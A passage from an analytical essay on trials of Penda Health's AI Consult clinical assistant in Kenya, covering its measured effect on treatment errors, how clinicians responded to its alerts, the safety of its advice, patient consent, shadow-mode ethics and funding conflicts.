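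The measured reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month (interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction) to 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues call the effect significantly greater in the second period and take this as evidence for active encouragement. But judging by the published intervals, the difference between the two periods has a p-value of about 0.07. For errors in ordering tests, the reduction was larger in the first month, at 13.8% against 10.3%. Encouragement was also not the only change, because Penda had spent the first month making the assistant faster and adjusting its alerts.

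The 12.7% is therefore the combined effect of the assistant, the coaching, the ranking and the knowledge that managers were watching. It may be the right figure for Penda, which provided all of these. A clinic that only installed the software might see an effect closer to the 4.3%. The later trial added no incentives to use AI Consult and still found better-rated records, so coaching probably isn't essential, although some clinicians may have kept habits from the earlier campaign.

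Penda could have used shadow mode to separate the effects of the software and the coaching. It could have coached a random half of the clinicians in each group, using the hidden alerts as examples for those without the assistant. Comparing the four resulting groups would also have shown whether the software and the coaching worked better together.

### Neglect or justified disagreement

An alert may stay red because the clinician never saw it, saw it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. At the time, red alerts were not reliably visible and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so the log shows that the alerts went unresolved but not whether anyone ignored them.

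In other cases the clinician had a good reason. One complained that AI Consult marked injections red even after the record said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The outside physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment check stayed red, compared with 34% where it ended green. They still found no error in about a third of the plans that stayed red.

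In the second trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' responses justified in 28.4% of cases.

A count of ignored alerts would miss much of this apparent failure. Clinicians disregarded 232 alerts, but the experts found 716 responses unjustified. In at least 484 of the unjustified responses, then, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. These clinicians may have acted on part of an alert and left out the part that mattered. But the experts had only the records, so they may have missed good reasons that clinicians never wrote down.

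Following an alert can also be a mistake, because the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. As with approval rates, a clinician who followed every alert would score better in the log than one who rejected only those 42.

Clinicians may not be good at telling good advice from bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get AI Consult's advice. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) the final record reflected the harmful advice at least partly. When beneficial advice gave clinicians a chance to remove a risk, they acted on it only about 22% of the time.

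The contrast is worrying but may be exaggerated. A later check of the most serious cases found that many of the "harmful recommendations" were the assistant endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Such a mistake stays in the final record if the clinician does nothing, whereas beneficial advice counts only if the clinician makes a change. The Nigerian study partly avoids this problem by comparing plans before and after the feedback. Health workers there followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

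### Randomising inside a live service

Usage logs from the older, voluntary version of AI Consult would have been a poor substitute for random assignment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that some clinicians saved it for complex or ambiguous cases. Comparing visits with and without it would therefore have made the assistant look worse than it was. Clinicians rated fewer than a third of its responses, and gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of those.

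Random assignment addressed that selection while clinicians kept their usual patients and workload, much as in the field experiments at software firms. Penda was introducing AI Consult regardless of the study and already kept the records, which helped Korom and colleagues study far more visits than a laboratory experiment could have covered.

This convenience depended partly on how the study handled consent. An ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form, which covers research on patient data, and did not require separate consent for the study. The study still left out 22% of eligible visits because patients had not agreed to the form. The second trial obtained written consent from patients and clinicians, and enrolled 9,702 of the 17,626 patients it screened, though some of the others were ineligible. Asking for specific consent respects patients' choices more fully, but it takes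 more staff and can make the sample less typical.

Shadow mode raises a harder ethical question. One patient in the control group, a young adult with chest pain, died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Penda did not yet know whether the assistant helped, which is the usual justification for a control group. But a future study could set a rule in advance to show the most urgent alerts to clinicians in both groups, though this would reduce the difference between the groups.

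Clinicians always knew whether they had the assistant. Those who had it may have taken more care because managers were following their scores, and blinding the raters doesn't remove that effect. Penda also revised AI Consult during the first month, and GPT-4o is now far behind current models. Newer models may give better advice but could also be harder for clinicians to question.

Both Kenyan studies took place at one provider, Penda, which has an unusually strong digital system. Penda had already raised adherence to clinical guidelines from about 40% to over 90% with an earlier, rule-based tool. A clinic with weaker care might gain more from AI Consult, or might lack the tests and medicines needed to follow its advice.

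OpenAI funded the first study, and its employees helped analyse and report it. The company has an interest in a favourable result. Outsiders can inspect the analysis code but not the patient data. The Gates Foundation funded the second trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, although it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the assistant. Two of the trial's researchers, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. The trial's independent experts also rated the AI group's records more highly, so OpenAI's role in the first study is unlikely to explain that finding.
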